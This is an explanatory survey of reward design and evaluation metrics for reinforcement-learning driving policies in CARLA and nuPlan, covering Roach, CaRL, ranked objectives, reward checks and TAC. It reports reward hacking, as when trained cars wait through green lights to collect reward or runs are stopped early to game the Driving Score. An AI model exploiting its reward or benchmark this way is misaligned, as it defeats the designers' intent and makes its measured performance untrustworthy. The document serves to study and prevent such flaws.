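*End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) trains a driving policy called Roach in CARLA with PPO. Roach's reward is the sum of five terms. Speeds are in metres per second, and $v^*$ is a "desired speed" that simple rules compute at every step.

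| Term | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Speed | $1 - \lvert v - v^*\rvert / 6$ |
| Position | $-0.5$ for each metre from the centre line of the route |
| Heading | minus the angle between car and route, in radians |
| Steering | $-0.1$ if the steering changes by more than 0.01 |
| End of drive | $-1 - v$ for a collision, red light or stop sign; $-1$ for straying more than 3.5 m from the route or standing still for more than 90 seconds |

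*PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still uses all five terms of this reward to train a policy that plans short trajectories instead of steering directly. Despite the reward's flaws, the policy outperforms earlier reinforcement-learning drivers on two CARLA benchmarks.

Suppose a car early in training is on an open road where the desired speed is 6 m/s. It drives at 3 m/s, a metre off the centre line and 30 degrees off course, with jerky steering. It earns 0.5 for speed but loses 0.5 for position, 0.52 for heading and 0.1 for steering, a total of about −0.62 per step. If it stood still on the centre line, it would earn zero. Good driving earns up to 1 per step, but the car has to go through a lot of negative reward before it discovers this. Jaeger and colleagues saw this problem when they trained with larger mini-batches, and on many routes the car never learned to drive.

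Some designers penalize standing still. *D'BEAST* (2026) gives a CARLA car one point per metre of progress, and subtracts 0.1 at every decision and another 0.4 if the car is standing still unnecessarily. At five decisions a second, a car that waits needlessly loses 2.5 points per second. The designer then needs a rule for when waiting is necessary, and the Roach reward shows how much can depend on such a rule.

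Its desired speed comes from *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019). As a car approaches a red light, the desired speed falls steadily to zero, and when the light turns green it returns to the maximum. This is obviously meant to make the car stop at red lights. But a car stopped at a red light is at exactly its desired speed, so it earns the full speed reward of 1 at every step. Driving never earns more than that, and the waiting car runs almost no risk of a collision.

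When the light turns green, a car that stays put earns no reward until the light turns red again. Jaeger and colleagues point out that lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so the wait is short. They trained policies with the Roach reward and found that some learned to stay stopped through the green phase. One policy was doing this after about two million training steps.

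An invented example shows why beginners in particular learn to use the loophole. Suppose a light is green for 10 seconds and red for 30, with ten time steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99.

| Behaviour when the light turns green | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Stay at the line through every green phase | about 35 |
| Drive badly: 0.6 in a normal step, 1% chance per step of a crash at 3 m/s | about 28 |
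| Drive perfectly: 1 in every step, no crashes | 100 |

Waiting earns more reward than driving badly but much less than driving well. The penalty for standing still too long hardly changes this, because it is 90 seconds away and is discounted to about 0.01% of its value. This fits what happened later in training, when many of the policies stopped waiting, presumably because they had learned to drive well enough to earn more reward by moving on. Even then they slowed down before green lights. In one recorded drive, the car slowed from 4 m/s to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger's group suspects that the car was trying to catch the next red light, which makes sense if it earns less than 1 per step on the open road.

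The rules that set the desired speed caused other odd habits, two of which Zhang and colleagues describe in their appendix. On multi-lane roads, Roach slowed for vehicles in neighbouring lanes because the rules had counted them as obstacles in training. It also tended to collide after right turns, where the rules failed to detect vehicles and pedestrians to the right of the car. In both cases, Roach was rewarded for driving that followed the rules' mistakes. Zhang's team recommended a better obstacle detector or a reward that doesn't depend on one.

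### Rewarding only the route

Jaeger and colleagues chose to do without the rules. Their policy, CaRL, learns from the reward

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in this step, each $p_t$ is a soft penalty between 0 and 1, and $T$ is a terminal penalty. The soft penalties reduce the reward for progress while the car does something undesirable:

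| Condition in CARLA | Factor |
|---|---|
| On the sidewalk or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Off the lane centre, outside junctions | falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Above the speed limit | falls from 1 to 0 over the first 8 km/h |
| Projected collision within one second | 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Uncomfortable driving | as low as 0.5, depending on how many of six limits the car breaks, for the next 500 steps |

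The episode ends if the car collides, leaves the road, runs a red light or stop sign, strays more than 30 m from the route, or stands still for more than 90 seconds. The penalty $T$ is 1 for collisions and running red lights, and 0 otherwise. On a 1 km route, a car doing 10 m/s earns 0.1 per step. If it crashes halfway, it loses the remaining 50 points, which are worth about 10 after discounting, so this loss is far larger than $T$. Jaeger's group keeps $T$ small because a large penalty early in training would teach the car not to set off.

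The first of the design's three principles is that the total reward is finite. A route is worth 100 points in total, and a car earns nothing for waiting at a traffic light of any colour, so it has no reason to wait at a green light until it turns red.

The second principle is that the reward specifies what the car should achieve, not how, so it contains no rule-based planner. The lane-position factor nearly breaks this principle, but Jaeger's group kept it because cars trained without it learned to drive and ignored the lanes. Because the factor multiplies the reward, it does less harm than a bonus would. A car standing still on the centre line earns nothing from it, and a car that drives 30 m in the oncoming lane to pass a parked van loses only 3 of its 100 points. If the car stayed behind the van, it would lose the points for the rest of the route.

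The third principle, described earlier, is that a perfect drive gets the highest possible score on both the reward and the benchmark. The reward and the benchmark could still rank two imperfect policies differently.

Because the reward is so simple, it gives the learning algorithm far less guidance. It did worse than the Roach reward until Jaeger and colleagues enlarged the mini-batches. They also chose PPO partly because it adds up rewards over longer stretches of driving. They warn that algorithms such as SAC may struggle with so little guidance, though they did not test any of these.

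Jaeger's group also had to change the reward for nuPlan. Drives there last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early, and a car that had finished could earn no more reward, so it lost nothing by crashing. This led the cars to drive aggressively. The group reduced the route reward to 40% of its size and added 0.4 for each of the 150 steps that the car survives. A car that finishes early now has a reason to avoid crashing, but a car that stood still safely for the whole drive would collect 60 of the 100 points.

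The researchers list further limits. They tested CaRL only in simulation and at up to 80 km/h. The CARLA tests covered seven types of hazard and used the same towns as training. The comfort limits in CARLA are loose because no human reference values exist for the simulator's vehicles, so the ride might be unpleasant in a real car. The reward also doesn't count time, so only discounting gives the car a reason to hurry. CaRL still misses highway exits and gets hit from behind by cars that run red lights.

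### Ranking objectives instead of adding them

CaRL still combines everything into one number. In a weighted sum, enough comfort or progress can outweigh a collision, and some published driving rewards score a crash higher than staying parked. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) keep the objectives separate and rank them: safety first, then risk (such as driving too close to others), lane keeping, progress and comfort. They call the ranking a preorder, which can also leave two objectives unranked relative to each other.

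For each objective and each available action, their network predicts the whole range of likely returns, not only the average. The method then builds an ideal profile for each objective from the best value that any action reaches at each point in that range. It scores each action by how far it falls short of this profile on average. If two actions' scores differ by more than a set tolerance, the better action wins regardless of the lower-priority objectives. Otherwise, the method compares them on the next objective. The car picks at random among the actions that remain after the last objective.

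A hypothetical car at a junction can stop, creep forward or go, and these actions score 0, −0.1 and −0.9 on safety. A tolerance of 0.2 rules out going but treats stopping and creeping as equal. If those two are also close on risk and lane keeping, the car chooses the one that makes more progress and creeps forward. With no tolerance, it would stop, because stopping scores highest on safety, which is compared first. Abouelazm and colleagues introduced the tolerance because a strict ranking can keep a car stationary for a negligible gain in clearance.

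They tested the method in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights, on one T-junction and two crossroads that the cars had not seen in training. Each method was trained with three seeds, and each trained policy drove the test three times. Two baselines used the same type of network with a weighted sum of the same objectives, one alone and one as an ensemble with five sets of outputs. The ensemble rules out the method's larger network as the explanation for its results. A third baseline learned the objectives separately and then averaged them. The next table gives percentages of drives, with standard deviations, at half and full traffic density. Both ranking rows use a tolerance of 0.2.

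| Method | Success, half | Success, full | Collision, half | Collision, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.7 ± 8.4 | 43.4 ± 17.7 | 24.8 ± 8.2 | 53.8 ± 16.3 |
| Weighted sum, ensemble | 70.4 ± 16.0 | 49.8 ± 16.4 | 27.2 ± 14.5 | 48.5 ± 15.6 |
| Separate objectives, averaged | 59.4 ± 4.2 | 39.1 ± 4.8 | 40.3 ± 3.9 | 60.4 ± 4.5 |
| Ranking, only when choosing actions | 81.6 ± 4.7 | 61.2 ± 4.4 | 13.6 ± 4.1 | 33.5 ± 4.5 |
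| Ranking, in training as well | 81.6 ± 3.0 | 63.7 ± 4.3 | 17.5 ± 2.9 | 35.3 ± 4.5 |

Ranking in training as well raised the success rate over the plain weighted sum by 8 percentage points at half traffic density, 17 at three-quarters and 20 at full density. The results also varied much less between runs. But the weighted sums all used one weighting scheme from the group's earlier work, so better weights might have closed some of the gap. The ranked policy still crashed in more than a third of drives at full density.

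The two bottom rows are surprising because safety is the top objective, yet the policies that ignored the ranking during training had the fewest collisions at every density. They also had fewer accidents when departures from the road were included. At full density, though, about 4% of their drives ended in neither success nor an accident, compared with 0.3% for the policies that used the ranking throughout. In those drives, the car probably got stuck or ran out of time. Training with the ranking may therefore have made the cars more decisive but not safer, although the differences are small enough to be noise.

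With ranked objectives, a designer cannot set an exchange rate between them, such as how much extra risk is acceptable to save a minute. No amount of progress makes up for a loss of safety beyond the tolerance, and any smaller loss is ignored. The tolerance also needs tuning, much as weights do. Doubling it to 0.4 cut the success rate at full density from 63.7% to 45.5%, about the level of the plain weighted sum.

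## Can a reward function be tested before training?

A designer can find some faults in a reward function with simple arithmetic, by imagining two drives, calculating the return of each, and checking whether the better drive has the higher return. This takes minutes, whereas training can take days, and a trained car may drive badly for reasons unrelated to its reward.

### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks of this kind and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They studied ten of the papers in detail and wrote to the researchers for missing information. Failing any of the first four checks shows a flaw in the reward function, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

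| Check | What counts as failing | Meaning | Survey result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behaviour with no guarantee that this is harmless | Flaw | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 examined in detail offered a guarantee |
| 2. Wrong order | People agree that one drive is better, but the other earns more | Flaw | 7 of 9 testable rewards |
| 3. Wrong risk | Driving earns more than staying parked even at an unacceptable crash rate | Flaw | 9 of 9 |
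| 4. Loophole | A trained car misbehaves, and the reward encourages it | Flaw | No blatant case, one subtle one |
| 5. Missing outcome | No term measures something people care about | Warning | Not counted |
| 6. Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | Warning | Not counted |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the trained car drove well | Warning | All 8 teams that described their process |
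| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the step length or the rules for ending a drive | Warning | 9 of 10 papers |

The loophole check needs a trained car, so strictly speaking it cannot be done before training. But once somebody has noticed odd behaviour, the check again takes only arithmetic. The designer compares the return of the observed drive with the return of the same drive without the odd behaviour. If the worse drive has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole.

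Double counting can be awkward to fix. A collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both cover damage to the car, so the designer may not realize how large the total penalty for a dent is. But the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear, so deleting either one would leave injuries or wear unpenalized.

Tuning the weights by trial and error is a warning sign because they may end up suiting one learning algorithm and one length of training. A later comparison between algorithms would then favour the one the designer used for tuning. Knox's team accepts trial and error when the designer is tuning separately defined shaping, or when watching the car drive has changed the designer's mind about what good driving is.

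### A crash against a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presume that any appropriate group of people would choose the parked car. Collisions appear to be impossible in one of the ten papers, which leaves nine rewards to test. The table shows six of them, labelled by task.

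| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, from the paper that introduced CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout in CARLA (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a desired speed (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town driving with planned manoeuvres (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Crossing a junction (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

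Only the reward functions in the last two rows score the parked car higher than the crash. In the first row, the car earns a point per metre, and Knox and colleagues assume that collision damage ranges from 0 to 1, with a weight of 0.00002. The penalty for wrecking the car therefore equals the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. The −3,711 in the fourth row comes mostly from a penalty for driving below the desired speed, which the parked car accumulates for six minutes.

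These sums depend on assumptions about speed and route length, and they leave out discounting, which Knox's group regards as an aid to learning rather than part of the task. The paper prints −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, but its formula and its final risk figure for that reward both give −2,342. One of the seven failures is less serious than it looks because it comes from a racing video game.

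Newer rewards can fail the same check. In CARLA, CaRL's reward gives 100 points for a full route and subtracts 1 for a collision, so a car that crashes halfway gets about 49 points and a parked car gets none. The nuPlan version by Jaeger and colleagues passes, because a parked car gets 60 points for surviving and a car that crashes halfway gets about 50.

### How much risk the reward accepts

A reward can put the parked car above a certain crash and still favour a car that crashes often. The third check therefore looks for the point at which driving and staying parked have the same average return. If a trip succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a crash halfway, this "indifference point" satisfies

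$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where $G$ is the return. Suppose a car makes 10 km trips, earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 20 for a crash. A successful trip is worth 10, a crash halfway is worth $5 - 20 = -15$, and staying parked is worth 0. Then

$$0 = 10p - 15(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.6$$

At that point, the car completes three trips for every two that end in a crash. It covers 30 km on the successful trips and 10 km on the others, so it crashes once every 20 km. Any car that crashes slightly less often has a higher average return than a parked one.

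Each kilometre earns one point and staying parked earns nothing, so the car breaks even when the number of kilometres between crashes equals the penalty for one crash. A designer who will tolerate only one crash per 500,000 km therefore needs a penalty of 500,000, as much as the car earns from 50,000 successful trips.

Knox and colleagues compared the break-even distances with American crash records, including a rough estimate for 16- and 17-year-olds driving while legally drunk. None of the nine rewards required driving as safe as that of the drunk teenagers. The strictest reward, for driving through a crowd, breaks even at 1.02 km per crash, a crash rate about 2,000 times the estimate for the teenagers. The junction reward breaks even at 0.11 km per crash.

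Distance is a harsh measure for these two tasks because the trips are short, about 40 metres through the crowd and 20 through the junction, and difficult throughout. If we count trips instead, the crowd reward breaks even at about 25 successes per crash and the junction reward at about five, which is still far more risk than most passengers would accept.

The same calculation can reveal flaws in rewards that pass the second check. Under CaRL's nuPlan reward, a car could crash at the halfway point in three-quarters of its drives, complete the rest, and still earn slightly more on average than a parked car. The nine-term PufferDrive reward described earlier gives about 1 for arriving and subtracts 4 for a collision at 10 m/s, so roughly four arrivals offset one such crash.

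A car trained with a lenient indifference point may still crash less often than that point allows. With a penalty of 20, a car that never crashes still earns more reward than one that does, if they make equal progress. The size of the penalty matters when driving more safely means making less progress. In the example, any risky habit that gains more than 20 km of progress for each extra crash increases the car's total reward.

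The designer also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Abouelazm and colleagues note that safety standards such as ISO 26262 and SOTIF do not define safety in a way that a designer could put into a reward function. Knox's group suggests expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so if a kilometre of travel is worth one dollar, the penalty for each expected death should equal the reward for 11.6 million kilometres.

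### Would a large penalty stop the car from driving?

One objection to a crash penalty of 500,000 is that a car early in training, when it crashes every kilometre, would learn to stay parked, because driving would lose it almost 500,000 points per kilometre. Staying parked would be the right choice given how badly it drives, but the car would then never get the practice it needs to improve.

Knox and colleagues reply that training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or that the designer can raise the penalty during training, as described earlier. They also point out that a lenient penalty does not really solve the problem, because it would still have to grow as the car improves. The same penalty can discourage crashes or discourage driving altogether, depending on how well the car drives at the time. In the example above, the penalty has to stay below the number of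 kilometres the car currently covers between crashes, or the car does better by not driving.

Some researchers now use such a schedule. *MILER* (2026), which trains cars in simulation for unstructured environments, starts with reduced penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving and raises them steadily over the first 2% of training. The stated purpose is to keep the car from learning to stand still. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes a related problem, in which collision penalties make the network's estimates of future reward too low. It recommends giving the cars enough positive reward alongside the penalties, especially early in training.

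A schedule does not remove the difficulty of learning from very rare crashes. CaRL trained for 300 million steps in CARLA, which is about 250,000 km at ten steps a second and an average of 30 km/h. Over that distance, a car that met the target of one crash per 500,000 km would probably not crash at all, so the algorithm would have almost no evidence for making it even safer. Faster simulators help a great deal. One of the Tartu models trained on 630 years of driving, which at the same average speed is about 166 million km, or about 330 crashes at the target rate.

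### Comparing many drives with people's preferences

Checking a crash against a parked car catches one fault, but a reward may misjudge other drives that the designer did not think of comparing. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend the comparison to many pairs. A person says which drive in each pair is better, a computer works out the returns, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how well the two orders agree:

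$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs whose order by return matches the person's ranking, and $Q$ is the number whose order is the opposite. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only in return, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only in the person's judgement. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In the paper's driving example, a successful drive earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. The fourth option is a gamble that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so its average return is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$. The reward function ranks the gamble above the parked car, while most people would presumably rank the parked car higher. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so TAC is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

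Without the gamble, the score would be a perfect 1, so a designer who ranks only guaranteed outcomes would miss the excessive tolerance of risk that the third check is meant to catch. TAC also weights every pair equally. Swapping any two neighbours in a ranking of four gives a score of 0.67, whether the pair is a parked car and a likely crash or two safe drives, one slightly smoother than the other.

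Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking drives that differ clearly in behaviour. They generated their examples with agents partly trained under different rewards, so some training came before the test. Recordings of human driving could be used instead. In a small grid world where an agent searches for food and water, scores from 12 well-chosen examples correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

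Eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners then chose between pairs of reward functions for the grid world. They picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time without TAC and 93% of the time with it. However, the "expert" ranking behind the scores came from the task's own evaluation metric, so the study did not test how well TAC works with inconsistent human judgements.

Designing a reward is harder than choosing between two. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set the weights of the eight reward terms in Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of landings, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change of weights, everyone could see the returns of both landings in each pair. Six of them also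 saw the TAC score.

| | Without TAC | With TAC |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 6 |
| Landings on the pad, as a share of attempts | 0.20 ± 0.20 | 0.63 ± 0.18 |
| Average number of weight adjustments | 50 | 44 |

The ranges are standard errors. Participants with TAC also reported 30% lower mental workload. The difference in landings is statistically significant ($p = 0.042$ in a one-sided test), but it depends on very few people. With five participants, a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20 imply that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If a second person's reward had worked as well, that group's average would have doubled.

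Manual tuning remained slow even with TAC, so Muslimani and colleagues developed Soft-TAC, which adjusts the weights automatically. It replaces the count of agreeing pairs with a smooth function of the difference in returns, so a computer can improve the score in small steps. They tried it in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, using preferences for fast, aggressive or timid driving.

The learned weights changed the driving in the intended directions. For fast driving, the method raised the weight on progress from the default of 1 to 7, and the average best lap fell from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds. For timid driving, it removed the reward for overtaking and raised the collision penalty from 0.5 to 2.4. The timid cars collided less than cars trained with the default reward and finished further back. The aggressive cars collided more than the default ones but did not finish significantly higher. In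 each case, the method adjusted only one or two weights in an existing reward, which is much easier than building a reward from scratch.

A coarser test of this kind can run without a person. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) has a language model write and revise reward functions, and accepts a revision as "order-preserving" if successful attempts earn more reward than unsuccessful ones. This avoids retraining an agent after every revision, but it doesn't measure how wrong a ranking is.

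### Checking every state of a model

Ranking a sample of drives tests a reward only on those drives. Model checking searches every state that a simplified mathematical model can reach. It either confirms that a rule always holds in the model or returns an example that breaks it. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) applies this method to rewards using UPPAAL, an existing model checker.

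Gu gives the example of a car whose only route is permanently blocked. If the reward penalizes waiting, the total may eventually exceed the penalty for a collision, so that crashing into the obstacle scores better than waiting. The roundabout reward in the survey by Knox and colleagues has this fault. It subtracts 0.1 points ten times a second and 10 points for a collision, which ends the drive. A car that waited for the full 50 seconds would lose 50 points, while one that crashed straight away would lose about 10.

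To make such faults easier to find, Gu writes the reward as an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. In the example, the automaton keeps separate totals for safety, progress and comfort. While the car drives normally, all three rise by one point per unit of time. When the car gets too close to an obstacle, the automaton enters a danger state in which the safety total falls and the other two stop rising. Another state lowers the progress total when the car moves away from its goal, and a further one lowers the comfort total when the car accelerates or turns too hard.

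The designer can then use UPPAAL to check whether a rule holds in every reachable state. Under one of Gu's rules, the weighted sum of the three totals must be zero or less whenever the automaton is in the danger state, so that progress and comfort cannot make up for danger. Read literally, the example automaton breaks this rule. With equal weights, a car that drives normally for ten units of time has 30 points, and it still has all 30 when it enters the danger state by getting too close to an obstacle.

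The collision rule has the same kind of fault. A collision divides the safety total by a large number such as 100. This penalizes a car with 50 points, but a car that has fallen to −50 after a long time in danger would rise to −0.5. Gu notes that the rule becomes unnecessary with a safety shield, a filter that UPPAAL computes before training to block any action that could lead to a crash.

Gu used the automaton to choose the weights of an ordinary reward function for a left turn at a junction. In checks that took less than 20 seconds on a laptop, Gu found weights under which the accumulated reward for progress outweighed the punishment for unsafe driving. Training with the automaton took 15.1 seconds, compared with 310.8 seconds for the ordinary reward function, because it needed 20 practice drives instead of 500. With a safety shield, both needed 20 drives and took about the same time.

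These guarantees hold only for the model. In one test, Gu rounded the car's measurements to one decimal place and had it sense its surroundings less often. Simulated cars got too close to an obstacle even with the shield. The other vehicles in the test followed fixed paths, and in earlier experiments with the same tool, the time to compute a shield grew exponentially with the length of the drive. Exhaustively searching a busy town with reacting traffic is therefore much harder.

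### What the learning algorithm finds

All of these tests examine how a reward function ranks drives or states, but training may never reach the top of that ranking because the learning algorithm can get stuck at a local optimum.

Raising a penalty, for instance, has no effect on a policy that no longer incurs it. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) used PPO to train policies to steer around pillars, without information about the pillars' thickness, and tested them on thicker ones. The researchers wanted a safety margin, so they raised the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, with ten seeds each. Neither increase reproduced the margin they got from an extra reward based on distance from the pillars, probably because a path that just misses the pillars in training incurs no collision penalty, whatever its size. They tried only those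 two increases, and a much larger one might have worked.

A reward function that fails a check can still train a car to drive well. CaRL's CARLA reward ranks a car that crashes halfway along its route above one that stays parked, yet Jaeger and colleagues used it to train a policy that scored 64 out of 100 on a CARLA benchmark, 42 points more than Roach. The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. The faulty ranking did little harm, presumably because the car learned to do better than either crashing or staying parked.

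A reward can also rank good driving far above standing still and fail in training, as the Roach reward did with larger mini-batches. The benchmark scores show how much the mini-batch size mattered:

| Reward | Score with mini-batches of 256 | Score with mini-batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The figures are means and standard deviations over five seeds. With large mini-batches, the Roach reward produced a car that had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer. Neither reward function changed between the two columns, so a test of the formula alone would have given each function the same result in both columns.

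## By what measure is one reward function better than another?

Jaeger and colleagues could compare the Roach and CaRL rewards because they scored every trained car on the same CARLA benchmark. The cars' returns could not have settled the matter. Here are two invented policies and their average results per trip under two reward functions:

| | Careful policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 8 km | 10 km |
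| Crashes | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Return under reward X (+1 per km, −20 per crash) | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Return under reward Y (+10 per km, −20 per crash) | 79.8 | 96.0 |

If these are the only two options, training under X produces the careful policy and training under Y produces the fast one. Each reward has its own scale, so 96 under Y can't be compared directly with 7.8 under X. Dividing Y by ten puts distance on the same scale, but the fast policy still scores higher under Y, 9.6 to 7.98, and lower under X. Each car will normally score higher than the other on the reward it was trained on. If the car trained under X earned more under Y than the car trained under Y did, training under Y probably got stuck on a worse policy.

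Researchers therefore need a measure that is separate from both rewards. Charraut's team, for example, compared V-Max's three rewards by accuracy, progress and comfort. Two such measures are the most common in the work described here, and each reduces a drive to a single number.

### CARLA's Driving Score

The Driving Score multiplies the share of a route that the car completes by a penalty for its infractions, then averages over all routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the current formula:

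$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i P_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_{ij}}$$

Here $R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ completed, $n_{ij}$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ on that route, and $c_j$ is a coefficient for how serious that type is. The previous version, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, multiplied the score by a fixed factor for every infraction.

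| Infraction | Coefficient $c_j$ (2.1) | $P$ after one infraction (2.1) | Factor per infraction (2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

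Both versions also penalize driving too slowly and getting stuck for more than four minutes in certain scenarios, and distance driven off the road earns nothing.

The two formulas give nearly the same score for a single infraction but diverge as infractions accumulate. Suppose a car hits four vehicles, evenly spaced along a route. Under version 2.0, it scores $100 \times 0.6^4 \approx 13$ if it finishes, but $50 \times 0.6^2 = 18$ if it stops halfway. When CARLA announced the new formula for March 2025, it said participants had learned to end the simulation partway through a route because continuing risked losing more points than it could gain. Under version 2.1, the same car scores 26 for finishing and 21 for stopping halfway. Jaeger's group used the 2.0 formula, so its scores are not comparable with version 2.1 scores.

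### When the penalty picks the winner

Suppose policy A, trained under one reward function, completes every route but commits one infraction on each. Policy B, trained under another, commits no infractions but completes only 75% of each route. If each infraction multiplies the score by 0.7, B scores higher, 75 to 70. If the factor is 0.8, A scores higher, 80 to 75. Changing the penalty factor therefore reverses the ranking of the two reward functions, even though both cars drive exactly as before.

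Both factors are realistic. Under version 2.1, A scores 71 if its infraction is running a red light and 80 if it is running a stop sign. By the same arithmetic, a car that has completed 75% of the route without an infraction, but is likely to run a red light before the end, still scores more by stopping. The new formula removes the incentive to stop early when infractions come at a steady rate, but not when the car can predict where it will commit one.

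Choosing the factor is a value judgement. In either version, a car that hits one pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without hurting anyone. Few people would call those drives equally good, but scoring both with one formula requires choosing how much harm counts against distance.

Choosing a metric that ignores infractions also affects which policy ranks higher. With improved training settings, Jaeger and colleagues' Roach policy completed 86% of its route distance on average, and their final CaRL policy completed 82%. Roach is ahead on route completion alone, but CaRL leads by 64 to 34 on the Driving Score, which also counts infractions.

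### nuPlan's closed-loop score

nuPlan treats the worst failures as conditions that a drive must meet. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, set out the score, which in full is

$$\text{CLS} = \text{NC} \cdot \text{DAC} \cdot \text{DDC} \cdot \text{MP} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 4\,\text{SC} + 2\,\text{C}}{16}$$

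The first four components multiply everything else, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. The thresholds below come from the nuPlan documentation (2023).

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| NC: no at-fault collision | 0 after hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or several objects; 0.5 after hitting one object, such as a traffic cone |
| DAC: drivable area | 0 if a corner of the car goes more than 0.3 m outside it |
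| DDC: driving direction | 0 after more than 6 m against the traffic within a second; 0.5 after more than 2 m |
| MP: making progress | 0 below 20% of the human driver's progress |
| TTC: time to collision | 0 if it ever falls below 0.95 seconds |
| EP: progress | Share of the human driver's progress, up to 1 |
| SC: speed limit | Falls from 1 with the size and duration of speeding |
| C: comfort | 0 if the car breaks any limit on acceleration, jerk or turning |

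In an otherwise perfect drive, one uncomfortable jolt lowers the score from 1 to 0.875. Covering only 60% of the human driver's distance has the same effect. The score measures progress against a human who often speeds, so Dauner and colleagues consider a perfect result practically impossible for a car that keeps to the speed limit.

These metrics can themselves fail the check that Knox and colleagues designed for reward functions, which requires a parked car to score higher than one that crashes halfway along its route. In CARLA, a car that hits a vehicle halfway and goes no further scores 29, while a parked car scores zero. nuPlan gives both cars zero, provided the human driver moved.

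nuPlan also offers an open-loop score, which measures how closely a planned path matches the human's without letting the plan move the car. Dauner's group modified an existing planner to average its predicted trajectories. The open-loop score rose from 83 to 84, but the closed-loop score fell from 59 to 50 under log replay and from 55 to 49 in traffic that reacted. A researcher using only the open-loop score would have kept the change as an improvement.

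### Training on the test

A designer can use the evaluation metric itself as the reward instead of designing a separate one. Dauner and colleagues did something close to this without reinforcement learning. Their planner, a version of which won nuPlan's 2023 competition, generated 15 possible paths, scored each with a near copy of nuPlan's metric, and followed the one with the highest score.

That scoring function became the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) of NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recorded scenes from nuPlan. The car plans the next four seconds once, and the simulator carries out the plan under log replay. The score is a shortened version of nuPlan's:

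$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \cdot \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, survey methods that improve a driving model after it has learned from human recordings. One common kind of reward, they write, uses benchmark scores such as PDMS directly. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses PDMS both to build its reward and to evaluate the result. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses PDMS more loosely, taking into account the importance of each PDMS component when setting its reward weights.

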